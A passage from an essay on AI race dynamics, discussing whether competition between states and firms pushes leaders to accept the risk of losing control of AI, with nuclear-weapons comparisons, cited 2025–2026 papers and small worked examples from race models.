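But two leaders can make the same choice with very different appetites for risk. With a stake of 100 in the invented example, a ruler who puts the harm from catastrophe at 100 and one who puts it at 390 would both speed up. Truman's case also tests dissent rather than restraint, because the scientists could object but could not stop him, and many of the politicians who could have made trouble for him wanted the bomb. The two decisions were not independent either, because each government was reacting to the other.

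The competitive explanation fits the earlier atomic bomb project less well. The project began out of fear of a German bomb, but Emery-Xu and colleagues, citing Daniel Ellsberg, note that it went on taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose.

### Whether competition decides

In 1979 the political scientist Kenneth Waltz gave the standard argument that competition matters more than the type of government. He argued that no world government protects states from each other, so each has to look after itself, and those that fail to keep up suffer. Democracies and dictatorships therefore come to behave in much the same way. Applied to AI, the argument often takes the form of a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is each state's best choice whatever the other does. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) likewise treats the United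 States and China as the two main actors in a race for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most mental work as well as people can.

Companies can be in the same position. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that once the market is large enough, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. In some circumstances, governments could improve matters by consolidating the industry or helping firms make binding commitments. A ruler could then make a difference by changing firms' incentives, even if no company could slow down alone without losing out.

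*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, October 2026) quotes a 2025 warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might tolerate a "double-digit risk of losing control" of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. This reasoning is compared to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". The warning is about how officials might reason, and a slogan is poor evidence of what governments would do.

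Suppose speeding up raised the chance of winning by 0.2 and the chance of losing control by 0.1. It would be worthwhile only if the leader thought defeat was at least half as bad as losing control. A personalist ruler who expected a victorious rival to overthrow and kill him might well think so. An elected leader who could retire safely after losing the race would have less personal reason to think so, but might still believe that defeat would end the country's freedom.

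Critics of the structural view doubt that states are in a prisoner's dilemma. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that racing is against a state's interest, because it raises several risks, may bring less advantage than expected and makes opponents more likely to race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two self-interested states and calculates how much each must stand to lose from racing before it prefers to pause. The leading state may be able to pause from a position of strength, while the one behind is tempted to cut corners to catch up. If pausing can be the better choice, a ruler's estimate of these losses could decide whether the state races or pauses.

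A ruler's perception of a race can also help create one. Rendall and colleagues argue that China does not yet appear determined to beat the United States to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and that American talk of a race could push it into one. They also cite Washington's repeated loosening of limits on chip exports to China as a sign that the United States has not consistently raced either. Washington has since tightened those limits, in November 2026, which weakens that evidence.

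Race pressure looks strong enough to push very different governments into developing the same dangerous technology, as it did with the hydrogen bomb. There is much less evidence that it makes them equally careless in developing it. The models' results depend on enmity, which is partly a ruler's judgement about what defeat would mean.

That judgement can affect safety in the rival's country too. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, when both sides know each other's capabilities, the laggard's enmity limits how safe the leading side can be. Suppose the leading side is ahead by 0.3 and the laggard's enmity is 0.6. The leading side can choose a safety level of 0.5, because the laggard would have to cut its own safety to 0.2 to win, and would then be no better off than if it had lost. If the laggard's enmity rises to 0.9, the leading side has to cut its safety to about 0.33 to stay ahead.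 Luck and secrecy would make the effect less exact in practice. Still, if China is the laggard, Xi's beliefs about how much defeat would hurt him could influence how carefully American companies work, no matter how well American institutions restrain the president.
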